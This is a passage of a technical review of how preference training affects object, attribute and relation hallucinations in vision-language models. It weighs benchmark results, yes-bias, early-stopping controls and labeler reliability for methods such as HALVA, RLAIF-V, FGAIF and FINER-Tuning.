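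The total MME score for the four subtasks rose by 5 points in the 7B model and 17 in the 13B model, but fell by 10 in LLaVA-1.6 13B. He and colleagues also report higher scores on four general tests and on AutoHallusion, which uses synthetic and edited images. In ROPE, another test, the model must name several marked objects at once. On images unlike its training data, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 46.9% when all the objects were of the same kind, but only from 4.7% to 5.5% when they were all different.

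### The case for a shared cause

If learned associations cause both invented objects and some other errors, training a model to invent fewer objects could also reduce those other errors. Sarkar and colleagues attribute many errors to things that often appear together in the training data, including objects and their usual attributes. For example, LLaVA-1.5 13B wrongly reported a toothpick beside a knife, fork and spoon, and overlooked some Legos, which rarely appear with cutlery.

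oDPO suits this argument particularly well. Both halves of its pair contain the same words, so how common a sentence is can't explain why it should be more probable with one image than with the other. The model has to use the image.

However, weakening a model's habits does not restore details that the vision encoder missed, and HALVA leaves the encoder and the connecting network unchanged. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PLANE*, attribute many hallucinations to such missing details, because common encoders focus on the main objects and neglect the rest. Similarly, in tests by He and colleagues, models with higher image resolution were better at noticing that an object had been removed.

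If habit is the shared cause, accuracy on colours should also improve more than accuracy on left and right, because objects often have a usual colour but rarely a usual side. The MMHal-Bench results for oDPO fit this prediction, with a small gain on attributes and a small loss on relations, but the results for HALVA are the reverse. In all three models that Sarkar and colleagues trained, the attribute score fell (by 0.17 to 0.28 points) and the relation score rose (by 0.14 to 0.67). A test that compared ordinary colours with unusual ones would be more informative than either set of results.

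### A changed tendency to answer "yes"

LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too readily. In one example from Sarkar and colleagues, it answers "yes" both when asked if a cloud is white and when asked if it is black.

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's AMBER score can rise if the model only requires more evidence before answering "yes". Suppose half of the claims it judges are false, as in AMBER's attribute questions, and it answers "no" to 50% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Its F1 is then 64.5, about the same as LLaVA-1.5 7B's. Suppose also that it scores how well the image supports each claim and answers "yes" above some threshold, and that the scores follow one normal distribution for true claims and another, equally wide, for false ones. Raising the threshold until the model rejects 75% of the false claims makes it reject about 17% of the true ones. F1 rises to 78, slightly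 higher than HALVA's 77.1, and accuracy rises from 72.5% to 79%, even though the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

HALVA's results fit this explanation well. The "yes" bias on HallusionBench fell by nearly half in both model sizes. The largest gain on AMBER was in the 13B model's relation score, which started below the score for always answering "no". Existence scores rose by 10 to 14 points on AMBER, where the answer to every existence question is "no", but fell by about one point on POPE, where half the answers are "yes". The attribute gain disappeared on MMHal-Bench, where the questions are open-ended and a plain "no" earns no advantage.

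MME only partly controls for this tendency. It has two questions for each image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores only 50 out of 200. But a model that answers "yes" too often still gains when it does so less, because it gets more of the "no" questions right.

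For oDPO, the clearest evidence comes from the test that He and colleagues built from 5,504 pairs of original and edited images. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" for 99.8% of the objects that were present and about 61% of those that LaMa had removed. After training, the figures were 98.5% and about 37%. In the threshold model above, a stricter threshold alone would have cut the "yes" rate for removed objects to about 32%, so the improvement doesn't require better perception, though the estimate is rough at such extreme rates. In LLaVA-1.6 13B, "yes" answers for objects that were present fell from 98.5% to 90.8%.

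oDPO also reduced invented objects in descriptions, which involve no yes/no questions, and the 7B model named slightly more of the real objects than before. A stricter threshold for "yes" cannot explain these results, so they support a real improvement on objects. There is no such evidence for attributes, relations or counts, because neither study counted those errors in descriptions.

### How much MME scores vary between runs

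Each MME subtask has only 60 questions. One more correct answer usually adds 5 points, because getting both questions about an image right earns extra points. The 7B HALVA model's 5-point gain on colour therefore amounts to about one more correct answer, and its 10-point gain on count to about two.

Yin and colleagues ran MME at least three times for each method and reported averages with standard deviations. The table shows their results for the 7B model next to the gains Sarkar and colleagues published.

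| MME subtask | Published HALVA gain, 7B and 13B | Standard deviation, untrained 7B | Standard deviation, HALVA 7B | HALVA 7B gain in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.0 and 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Count | 10.0 and 8.3 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Position | 1.7 and 8.4 | 20.3 | 1.9 | 17.7 |
| Colour | 5.0 and 10.0 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The position score varied by 13 to 20 points for the untrained model and some of the others, but by only 1.9 for HALVA and 3.5 for HA-DPO. These standard deviations are unreliable because they come from so few runs. Some entries may also be copying errors, since VCD, which changes how the model picks words, has a position result identical to the untrained model's count result (115.00 ± 15.76).

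These runs used a temperature of 0.5, so the model picked its words partly at random. A model that always writes the most probable word would give the same answers each time, so the spread does not apply directly to scores obtained that way. The spread does show that for many questions, two answers have similar probabilities, and a small change in training could flip the answer without improving perception. The untrained model's total was also 93 points lower in these runs than in those of Sarkar and colleagues, a bigger difference than any gain from training.

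HALVA's published gains on count and position are all smaller than the untrained model's standard deviation. Its gain on position was larger in the repeated runs, at 17.7 points, but with three runs that is only about one and a half standard errors. HA-DPO's published 21.7-point loss on count became a 3.9-point gain in the repeated runs. Its loss on colour reappeared, at 7.3 points instead of 11.7.

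Yin and colleagues also tested two forms of training that are closer to using objects alone, although both change the vision encoder instead of training on preferred answers. OHD-Caps, an encoder trained to recognise captions with wrong objects, changed LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores by less than 6 points on every subtask. The other form added an encoder module, trained on captions that mainly list objects, to a smaller model called Vary Toy. This raised existence by 9.7 points and colour by 7.7, left position unchanged and lowered count by 4.3. The colour gain could be transfer, but it may have little to do with objects, because a module trained on captions about spatial relations raised colour by 15.7 points, about twice as much.

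Their test for free descriptions, GIFT, splits each description into statements about objects, attributes and relations and calculates the share that are false. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, that share was 23.4% without extra training, 23.4% with HA-DPO and 22.8% with OHD-Caps. GIFT could miss a small improvement in one type of statement because it pools all three and its automatic judgments match people's on only 84% of statements.

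## How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

Many of the trained models in the earlier sections also named fewer of the objects that were in the image, which can lower a CHAIR score by itself. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much of the improvement an untrained model can match just by ending its descriptions sooner.

Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on preference pairs. RLAIF-V learned from another model's checks of single claims, CHAIR-DPO from an object detector, and HA-DPO from answers with hallucinations inserted. CSR learned from its own scores, corrected with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. All four described the same 500 COCO images, given the same prompt.

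| Model | Wrong object mentions (CHAIRi, %) | Coverage (%) | Different objects named per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, untrained | 14.39 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 |

(Here "untrained" means without preference training.) Coverage fell in all four, from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%.

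Other researchers had already noticed this trade-off. Compagnoni and colleagues reported that CHAIR-DPO lost 5.1 points of coverage on AMBER. In their comparison, a rival method, REVERSE, invented objects in fewer descriptions than CHAIR-DPO (10.2% against 14.7%), but its coverage fell from 51.7% to 26.9%, so ranking methods by hallucination alone can be misleading. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates text without training it. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and coverage tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73. *HallE-Control* (2023) found that models did about equally badly once their captions had similar lengths and numbers of objects. None of these results shows how much of a trained model's gain would remain at equal coverage.

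### Stopping the untrained model early

A language model ends its answer by choosing a special end token. At every step Lee adds a constant *b* to that token's score, which makes the model stop sooner. The models use greedy decoding, which means they always choose the token with the highest score. The caption therefore ends at the first step *t* where

$$\ell_t(\text{end})+b\;\ge\;\max_{v\neq\text{end}}\ell_t(v),$$

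with ℓ_t(*v*) standing for the log-probability of token *v* at that step. Before that step the constant changes nothing, so the shorter caption is the beginning of the original caption, word for word. Perception cannot have improved, because the model makes exactly the same statements until it stops.

Lee raises *b* until the untrained model's coverage equals the trained model's, then compares their hallucination rates. Lee chooses *b* on half the images and compares the models on the other half, over several random splits, because choosing *b* on the comparison images would fit it to chance variation in them.

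Let *H* be the hallucination rate, *R* the coverage, and *S*(*R*) the untrained model's hallucination rate when it stops early enough to have coverage *R*. Lee defines the raw gain, the stopping-controlled gain and the stopping share as

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H_{\text{untrained}}-H_{\text{trained}},\qquad \Delta_S=S(R_{\text{trained}})-H_{\text{trained}},\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}.$$

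RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from the untrained model's 14.39 to 3.39, a raw gain of 11.00 points. When the untrained model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage of 68.4%, its CHAIRi is 7.65, so the stopping-controlled gain is 7.65 − 3.39 = 4.26 points. The stopping share, the part of the raw gain that could be had by stopping early, is 1 − 4.26/11.00, or 61%.

Early stopping works because the later part of a caption is less reliable. The full captions average 7.4 object mentions and the shortened ones 4.6. These averages and the two error rates imply that about 25% of the mentions in the discarded part were wrong, compared with under 8% in the part that remained.

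### Gains at equal coverage

Lee repeated the comparison on a second set of 500 COCO images and on AMBER's descriptions. Each cell shows the raw gain, the stopping-controlled gain and, in brackets, the stopping share.

| Model | First COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00, 4.26 (61%) | 11.86, 4.99 (58%) | 4.46, 3.58 (20%) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49, 2.39 (77%) | 11.84, 4.61 (61%) | 4.39, 1.56 (64%) |
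| CSR | 8.90, 1.28 (86%) | 9.62, 2.46 (74%) | 3.09, −0.10 (103%) |
| HA-DPO | 2.32, −1.49 (164%) | 4.18, 1.09 (74%) | 0.89, −0.14 (115%) |

Early stopping reproduces 58% to 86% of the CHAIRi gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR on the two COCO sets. A share above 100% means the untrained model did better than the trained one at equal coverage. HA-DPO's gains are so small that its shares are close to meaningless, and the 95% interval on the first set runs from −432% to 897%.

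Controlling for caption length instead of coverage would have hidden most of the effect of naming fewer objects. When Lee matched the number of words, early stopping reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gains. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the untrained model but names about one fewer object in each. The length filter on its training pairs evidently kept the captions long but didn't prevent the drop in objects named.

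Lee also combined accuracy and coverage in an object F1 score. Unlike CHAIRi, this score counts each object only once per caption, which matters because well over half of the object mentions in these captions are repeats. By that count, 26.4% of the objects the untrained model names are invented, against 7.4% for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's 92.6% precision and 68.4% coverage give it an F1 of 78.7, compared with 76.9 for the untrained model. That gain narrowly misses statistical significance and shrinks to 0.5 points on the second set. None of the four trained models has a significant gain on either set, and CSR is significantly worse on the second. But F1 weights precision and coverage equally, so someone who minds an invented object more than a missing one could still reasonably prefer the trained models.

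The stopping share measures how much of the gain early stopping can match, but the training may have worked differently. Lee makes no causal claim, and a further experiment suggests that the trained models don't simply stop too soon. Lee lowered the end token's score to make them write more. On the first COCO set, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost coverage before many captions reached the length limit, and at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. Yet the untrained model's caption of the same image named nearly half of the real objects that the trained models had missed. The training seems to have changed which objects the models name, even when they write more.

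The untrained model may also be able to do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe the images "briefly", its CHAIRi fell to 11.46 and its coverage to 79.0%. Early stopping gives a CHAIRi of 13.15 at the same coverage. This difference is within the margin of error on COCO, but the brief prompt also did better on AMBER, by more than the margin of error. A better way of prompting the untrained model or shortening its descriptions might therefore match more of the trained models' gains than the table shows.

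### What remains for RLAIF-V

At equal coverage, RLAIF-V keeps an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 points on the COCO sets, and the 95% intervals exclude zero on both. On AMBER, 3.58 of the 4.46 points remain. Its coverage there fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, so early stopping had only a small drop to match. AMBER includes more kinds of object than COCO, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to lower coverage.

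Lee also measured how much each trained model lowered the probability of every object word in the untrained model's captions, with the text held fixed. RLAIF-V made real objects about 15 times less probable and invented objects about 1,000 times less probable (geometric averages, converted from Lee's logarithms), so the reduction was about 67 times as large for invented objects. With a different image in the prompt, that ratio fell to about 2.3, so RLAIF-V's preference for real objects depends mostly on what is in the image.

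CHAIR-DPO had a ratio of only 1.7, and the ratio was the same when the model was given the wrong image. The model may have learned which kinds of object are often wrong, regardless of what the image shows. Yet CHAIR-DPO still keeps a gain of 2.4 to 4.6 points at equal coverage on COCO. A gain at equal coverage therefore does not prove that a model uses the image better, and the case for RLAIF-V depends on both its gain at equal coverage and its ratio.

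RLAIF-V's results are less favourable on POPE's yes/no questions, where its accuracy was 3.4 to 5.6 points lower than the untrained model's. It answered "yes" to about 34% of the questions, although "yes" is correct for half of them. When Lee shifted the untrained model's threshold so that it said "yes" as often as RLAIF-V, its accuracy came within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's, and the two models gave the same answer to about 97% of the questions. A stricter threshold, which could also explain HALVA's scores on AMBER, therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect of RLAIF-V's training on these answers. If the training taught the model to tell real objects from invented ones, the improvement appears in its descriptions, not in its answers to POPE.

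These findings come from a preprint by one author, who tested one base model with greedy decoding and one description prompt. The two image sets don't overlap, but both come from COCO. Larger or newer models might lose less coverage. The result for RLAIF-V does not seem to depend on Lee's software, since a rerun with LLaVA's original code gave a stopping-controlled gain of 4.15 points instead of 4.26.

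### Fewer objects and fewer wrong colours

Lee measured only objects, so we can only infer the effect on other errors. Suppose a caption names ten real objects and gives one colour for each, and 20% of the colours are wrong, which makes two wrong colours on average. If training makes the model name only seven of those objects, the average falls to 1.4. This is a 30% drop in colour errors, even though the model still gets 20% of the colours wrong.

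The effect in Lee's models would probably be smaller. They name about a third fewer objects, but many of the objects they no longer name were invented, and a colour given to an invented object does not count as an attribute error. Coverage is therefore the better guide. It fell by 15% to 19% on the first COCO set in the three models with the largest losses. If the models gave one colour per real object, a drop of that size would reduce two wrong colours to 1.6 or 1.7.

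The number of colour errors could also rise. RLAIF-V writes about 17 words per object mention, compared with 12 for the untrained model. If some of the extra words add detail about the objects, the captions may contain more statements about colour, material and position, and therefore more mistakes. Nobody has counted what the extra words describe.

Dividing by the number of claims corrects for making fewer statements, but not for choosing easier ones. Suppose that in the ten-object caption, the model gets the colour wrong 40% of the time for three small background objects. Those three account for 1.2 of the two expected errors, which leaves 0.8 for the other seven. If the model stops naming the background objects, its colour error rate falls from 20% to 11%, again with no change in how it perceives colour.

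Something like this seems to happen when a model learns to stop earlier. Ordinary training on long captions discourages a model from ending its caption at any point where the example continues. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) removed that pressure by leaving the end token out of the calculation at those points, and added no feedback on whether statements were true. After this training on LLaVA's usual instruction data, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote captions about a quarter shorter, and its CHAIRi fell from 15.4% to 11.3%. The paper also used FaithScore, a metric that splits a caption into single facts of all types and checks each against the image. The share of facts that failed the check fell from 13.0% to 11.6%. In MiniGPT-v2, trained the same way on detailed captions, it fell from 14.4% to 10.1%. FaithScore pools the error types, so the whole fall could be due to objects, but the results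 show that the error rate per claim can improve without feedback on what is true.

### Comparing the same objects

A fairer test of transfer compares what the two models say about the same things. For each image, take the real objects that both captions name, the one from before training and the one from after. For each error type *k* and each model, the error rate is then

$$e_k^{\text{shared}}=\frac{\text{wrong claims of type }k\text{ about shared objects}}{\text{all claims of type }k\text{ about shared objects}}.$$

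In the example with the background objects, the seven objects that both captions name have an expected 0.8 wrong colours, or 11%, both before and after training, so the apparent improvement disappears. To make the same comparison for a relation, both captions would have to name both objects, and for misread text both would have to mention the same sign.

A model could still lower this rate by naming a dog but no longer saying what colour it is, so the comparison should also be run on only the objects that both captions give a colour. Early stopping then shows no improvement, as it should, because the shortened caption copies its colours from the full one. The objects that both models mention are probably the easy ones, so this measure is weak evidence about small or unusual objects, and coverage still has to be reported next to it.

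The closest existing method is *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). A language model extracts the objects, attributes and relations from a vision-language model's description and matches them with human annotations. *VALOR-EVAL* then scores each type for faithfulness, the share of the description's claims that are right, and coverage, the share of the annotated facts that the description mentions. It puts colour and number in the same category, and it does not limit comparisons between two models to the objects that both name.

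Of the ten models that Qiu and colleagues tested, Emu2 was the most faithful on objects, at 94.2%, but it covered only 14.1% of them, the lowest share. Its statements about the colour and number of objects were right only 66.7% of the time, the second-lowest score. LLaVA-1.5 scored lower on objects (72.1%) but higher on their colour and number (74.6%). The image sets are small (27 images for colour and number), but as in AMBER's results for different models, accuracy on objects was a poor guide to accuracy on their attributes.

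Lee's captions would be enough for a first attempt. The published figures imply that about 96% of the real objects RLAIF-V names on the first COCO set, or roughly 950 objects, also appear in the untrained model's captions. If both models gave a colour for half of these shared objects and got 20% of the colours wrong, each error rate would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a small change in colour perception, but it would show whether colour errors had fallen anywhere near as much as RLAIF-V's wrong object mentions, which fell by 75% to 76% on the two COCO sets and by 59% on AMBER.

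## Training directly on attributes and relations

RLAIF-V, HSA-DPO and AVES-DPO all check some attributes and relations, but each merges its checks into a single preference between two answers, so it is hard to tell what effect each check had. *FGAIF* gives each type of error its own reward. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge and trains models on questions that contain one false detail.

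### A separate reward for each error type

FGAIF, which Liqiang Jing and Xinya Du developed in 2024, trains the original LLaVA 7B. The model describes COCO images, and ChatGPT lists the facts in each part of a sentence as objects, attributes or relations. For a sentence about a cat lying on a red velvet couch, the list has two objects, two attributes (red and velvet) and one relation. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each fact against the image. A part of a sentence gets the label "attribute error" if any of its attribute facts is wrong, and the same rule applies to objects and relations.

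Three reward models, one for each type, learn to predict these labels from 3,500 examples. The main model then writes new descriptions, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes those with higher rewards more probable. Each part of a sentence gets one reward, which goes to its last token, and the other tokens get none. For part *i*, the reward is

$$R_i=-\left(w_o\,v_{o,i}+w_a\,v_{a,i}+w_r\,v_{r,i}\right).$$

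The three *v* terms are the reward models' verdicts on that part for objects (*o*), attributes (*a*) and relations (*r*), and each *w* is the weight of that type. The minus sign makes the verdicts penalties.

Suppose a verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. "Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bench" then scores −(*w_a* + *w_r*), where *w_a* is a single penalty for both wrong colours and *w_r* is the penalty for the wrong side. The wrong number probably adds no penalty, because in an example that Jing and Du give ChatGPT, "several cows" is reduced to the fact that there are cows.

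In the example with the blue bus, "a red bus" gets −*w_a* and "a blue bus and a car" gets −*w_o*, so their ranking depends on the weights, while CHAIR-DPO always ranks the red bus higher. "A bus" gets no penalty. Like the RLAIF-V score, this reward penalises errors and gives nothing for correct details, so a model can increase it by mentioning fewer colours and positions.

### Removing one reward at a time

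Scores by error type are available only for the full method, on MMHal-Bench's scale from 0 to 6. Compared with LLaVA 7B, the score rose from 0.00 to 3.58 on questions about absent objects, from 1.25 to 3.21 on attributes and counting together, and from 2.00 to 3.33 on spatial relations, though the relation score comes from only twelve questions.

To find out what each reward contributes, Jing and Du repeated the training with one of them missing. All figures are percentages.

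| Rewards used | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | POPE F1 | FaithScore | MMHal-Bench, answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.9 | 6.2 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 36 |
| No object reward | 4.7 | 6.8 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 56 |
| No attribute reward | 4.1 | 6.3 | 82.4 | 90.3 | 45 |
| No relation reward | 4.2 | 6.4 | 82.6 | 90.3 | 44 |
| One merged reward | 4.7 | 7.0 | 81.4 | 89.5 | 60 |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 7.0 | 81.0 | 89.1 | 67 |

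Removing any one of the rewards worsened every score, and removing the object reward worsened them most. These scores can't show whether removing the attribute reward brought back wrong colours, because CHAIR and POPE check only objects, while FaithScore and the MMHal-Bench total combine all error types. FaithScore was 90.3 both without the attribute reward and without the relation reward. It also checks facts one by one, much as FGAIF's labeling does, so it may miss the same errors.

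The differences in CHAIRs are tiny. Across the 1,000 test images, dropping the attribute reward added one description with an invented object, and the whole method removed eight. LLaVA 7B has a CHAIRs of 22.0, but the version without reinforcement learning is already at 7.0, so most of the improvement over LLaVA 7B does not come from the feedback. The MMHal-Bench differences are larger, at about nine answers out of 96 for the attribute reward and 19 for the object reward.

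The merged reward did much worse than three separate ones, but that version also used the older training procedure from LLaVA-RLHF, with one reward for the whole response. The comparison changes two things at once, so merging the types may not explain the whole gap. No run used the object reward alone, which would have tested transfer directly if errors were counted by type.

### How well labelers judge attributes and relations

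FGAIF relies on LLaVA-1.5 to recognise wrong attributes and relations. Jing and Du argue that models hallucinate less when they only have to give a short answer, but those answers can still be wrong.

*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both of them on this ability. It used fixed rules to generate questions about objects, attributes and relations from images and captions, and made false versions by swapping in details that don't fit the image. The table shows their results on yes/no questions based on COCO captions. The first figure in each cell is accuracy. The second is the published recall, which appears to be the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no", so guessing would score about 50.

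| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 90.8, 89.8 | 83.6, 85.2 | 66.2, 73.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.6, 81.4 | 61.0, 76.2 | 57.5, 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.2, 77.5 | 27.9, 56.7 | 47.9, 69.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 70.8, 70.2 | 34.3, 59.7 | 42.1, 66.6 |

(The recall must be an average over both kinds of question, because the published F1 is often lower than both precision and recall. That can't happen when all three describe one kind.)

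LLaVA-1.5 did barely better than guessing on attribute questions. The two figures for the 7B model imply that it got over 85% of one kind of attribute question right and under 28% of the other. Because the model tends to answer "yes", the second kind is probably questions about false attributes, which a labeler has to catch.

Part of the gap between types comes from the scoring. If a model gets the question about an object wrong, Yan and colleagues also mark its answers about that object's attributes and relations as wrong. This rule lowered overall accuracy by 6.0% for GPT-4V and 4.2% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. It could explain most of GPT-4V's small gap between objects and attributes, but not LLaVA-1.5's large one.

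Newer models are better labelers, but the order is the same. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models mark the errors in about 3,000 captions from HalLoc, an independent benchmark. The table gives the percentage of errors each model found.

| Model | Object errors | Attribute errors | Relation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
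| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 14.6 |
| HalluScope-8B | 92.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |

Identifying an error's type is even harder than finding the error. GPT-5.5 both found and correctly classified only 31.5% of the relation errors. This matters for methods such as FGAIF, which use a separate reward for each type of error.

These percentages do not count false alarms, so a model that marked every word would score 100%. Xiao, Kim and colleagues checked for false alarms on their own data by asking InternVL3.5-8B, an open model from 2025, whether details that people had annotated were in the image. The model wrongly rejected 3.6% of the objects, 8.5% of the attributes and 17.2% of the relations.

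Together, these two weaknesses make a labeler's rejections less reliable for attributes and relations than for objects. Suppose 20% of the claims of each type are wrong, and a labeler finds errors as often as GPT-5.5 and raises false alarms as often as InternVL3.5-8B. Out of 100 claims about objects, it would reject 17 wrong ones and 3 correct ones, so about 86% of its rejections would be right. For attributes, 68% would be right. For relations, it would reject about 13 wrong claims and 14 correct ones, so fewer than half of its rejections would be right. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to avoid stating relations more than to state them correctly.

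A single attribute score can also hide opposite errors. *Before the Token Commits* (2026) tests models that produce text by diffusion, filling in many words over several passes rather than writing them in order. These models tended to accept false statements about shapes and reject true ones about materials. A labeler with the same biases would approve wrong shapes and discourage correct statements about materials. Lim and colleagues reduce this problem for AVES-DPO by letting their verifiers answer "unclear" when an attribute is hidden or ambiguous.

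Training can make a model better at labeling errors. HalluScope-8B, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on nearly 30,000 examples of marked errors, caught 87.7% of relation errors, up from 14.6% before the training. Its advantage is smaller on a test that also counts false alarms. On 500 answers from the *RLHF-V* data, it scored 55.2 for marking the right passages, compared with 40.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 53.2 for Gemini-3-Flash.

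### Questions with one false detail

Xiao, Kim and colleagues first asked InternVL3.5-14B yes/no questions whose correct answer was always "no". When the question named a single absent object, the model answered correctly about 80% of the time on one set of images. When a longer question described the scene with several true details and one false one, accuracy fell to about 20%. This may help explain why RLAIF-V's labeler did much better when it judged one claim at a time than when it graded whole answers.

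Their FINER benchmarks measure the same weakness by type. Each image comes with a list of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. People made these lists for the 560 COCO images in FINER-CompreCap. For the 5,000 images in the larger benchmark, FINER-DOCCI, Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted the lists from long captions that people had written. A language model then writes four false alternatives for each entry.

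Suppose an image shows a cat and a door frame, and "pillar" is a false alternative to "door frame". The question is whether the model can see a cat and a pillar. One of the five possible answers says yes. The other four say no and state what is there instead, and only one of them names the cat and the door frame. There are four settings:

- questions about up to six objects
- questions about up to five attributes of one object
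- questions about up to three relations of one object
- "what" questions with a false attribute, such as what the dog with yellow fur is standing under when its fur is brown (the right answer corrects the colour)

Every question whose answer is "no" has a counterpart whose answer is "yes", and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always says "no" therefore scores zero, which removes the main problem with AMBER's F1. Guessing scores 4%, and people scored 90% to 97.5% on small samples.

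The language model that writes the alternatives for FINER-CompreCap isn't given the image, so some alternatives are true. For example, it proposed replacing "wall" with "ground" when the ground was plainly visible. To catch such errors, Qwen2.5-VL-72B tries to pick the true entry out of the five. If it confidently picks one of the alternatives instead, the language model writes a new one.

### Training on false details

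The training method, FINER-Tuning, uses other images and another language model, Phi-4-14B. Phi-4 takes a phrase from a long caption and changes one detail, for example turning "car with yellow bumper" into "car with chrome bumper". The training data includes questions about both versions. For the false version, the preferred answer says no and gives the right detail, and the rejected answer says yes. For the true version, the preferred answer says yes and the rejected answer says no. Training uses standard DPO on 40,000 to 160,000 pairs, depending on the model.

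No labeler has to judge relations here, because the caption already gives the true version. The researchers can also make as much relation data as they want, whereas the developers of HSA-DPO blamed their weak result on a shortage of relation errors. However, Xiao, Kim and colleagues describe a visual check for the benchmarks but none for the training pairs, so some of the details Phi-4 changed may still be true of the image. The method also doesn't use the model's own mistakes, so it trains the model to spot errors in a question rather than to avoid the errors it tends to write.

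The table shows the percentage of question pairs answered correctly on FINER-CompreCap before and after training.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
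| InternVL3.5 14B | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |

Every score rose, and the largest gain was LLaVA-1.6's 25.4 points on attributes. InternVL3.5-14B gained 24.2 percentage points on relations, which Xiao, Kim and colleagues highlight as 24.2%. That puts it ahead of the 38B version without this training, at 66.8. On FINER-DOCCI, InternVL3.5-14B gained between 7.3 and 15.6 points, again most on relations.

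Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the task, because the benchmarks ask about objects, attributes and relations in the form "Can you see … in this image?", which is also one of the five forms in the training data. Including true questions was also important. InternVL3.5-8B's relation score rose from 49.8 to 64.1 when it trained on both true and false questions, but only to 52.4 when it trained on false ones alone.

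### Results on eight existing tests

Other benchmarks give a better idea of how far the improvement extends. DASH tests for objects that models often wrongly report, RePOPE is POPE with corrected answers, CRPE tests relations, and HaloQuest contains many questions with a false premise. The table shows accuracy, except for HaloQuest, which has its own score, and MMHal-Bench, where lower is better.

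| Test | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3.5 8B | InternVL3.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 58.0 → 57.4 | 74.6 → 76.6 | 68.3 → 74.5 | 55.8 → 61.3 |
| POPE | 88.2 → 88.8 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 89.4 | 89.5 → 90.2 |
| RePOPE | 92.3 → 93.2 | 92.4 → 92.8 | 91.5 → 93.1 | 91.8 → 93.6 |
| HallusionBench | 33.0 → 36.3 | 65.4 → 68.5 | 71.0 → 73.0 | 69.5 → 71.2 |
| AMBER yes/no | 78.1 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 85.8 | 88.2 → 88.6 | 88.0 → 89.4 |
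| CRPE, relations | 56.5 → 56.0 | 69.9 → 70.7 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 67.2 → 69.0 |
| HaloQuest | 44.2 → 63.5 | 74.8 → 80.8 | 62.4 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 71.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with an error | 43 → 40 | 18 → 15 | 19 → 14 | 11 → 10 |

The scores improved in 30 of the 32 cases, but the results for relations are disappointing. The models gained between 8 and 24 points on FINER-CompreCap's relation questions, but their CRPE scores changed by only −0.5 to +1.8 points. If the training had made the models much better at seeing how objects relate, their CRPE scores should have risen more. The models seem mainly to have learned to notice when a question contains a false detail.

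HaloQuest reports a similar result. The four models gained between 8 and 31 points on its questions with a false premise. On its visually difficult questions, which have no false premise, two of the models stayed level and the other two lost 0.6 points. Spotting a false premise is useful because users do ask about things that aren't there, but it isn't the same as describing a scene more accurately.

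LLaVA-1.6's gain on AMBER comes almost entirely from relations, where its accuracy rose from 58.7 to 78.8. It started at about the level of a model that always answers "yes", so some of that gain could come from better balance. In the other three models, relation accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. (The figures for InternVL3.5-8B are not fully consistent, because its total is higher than its accuracy on any of the three types.)

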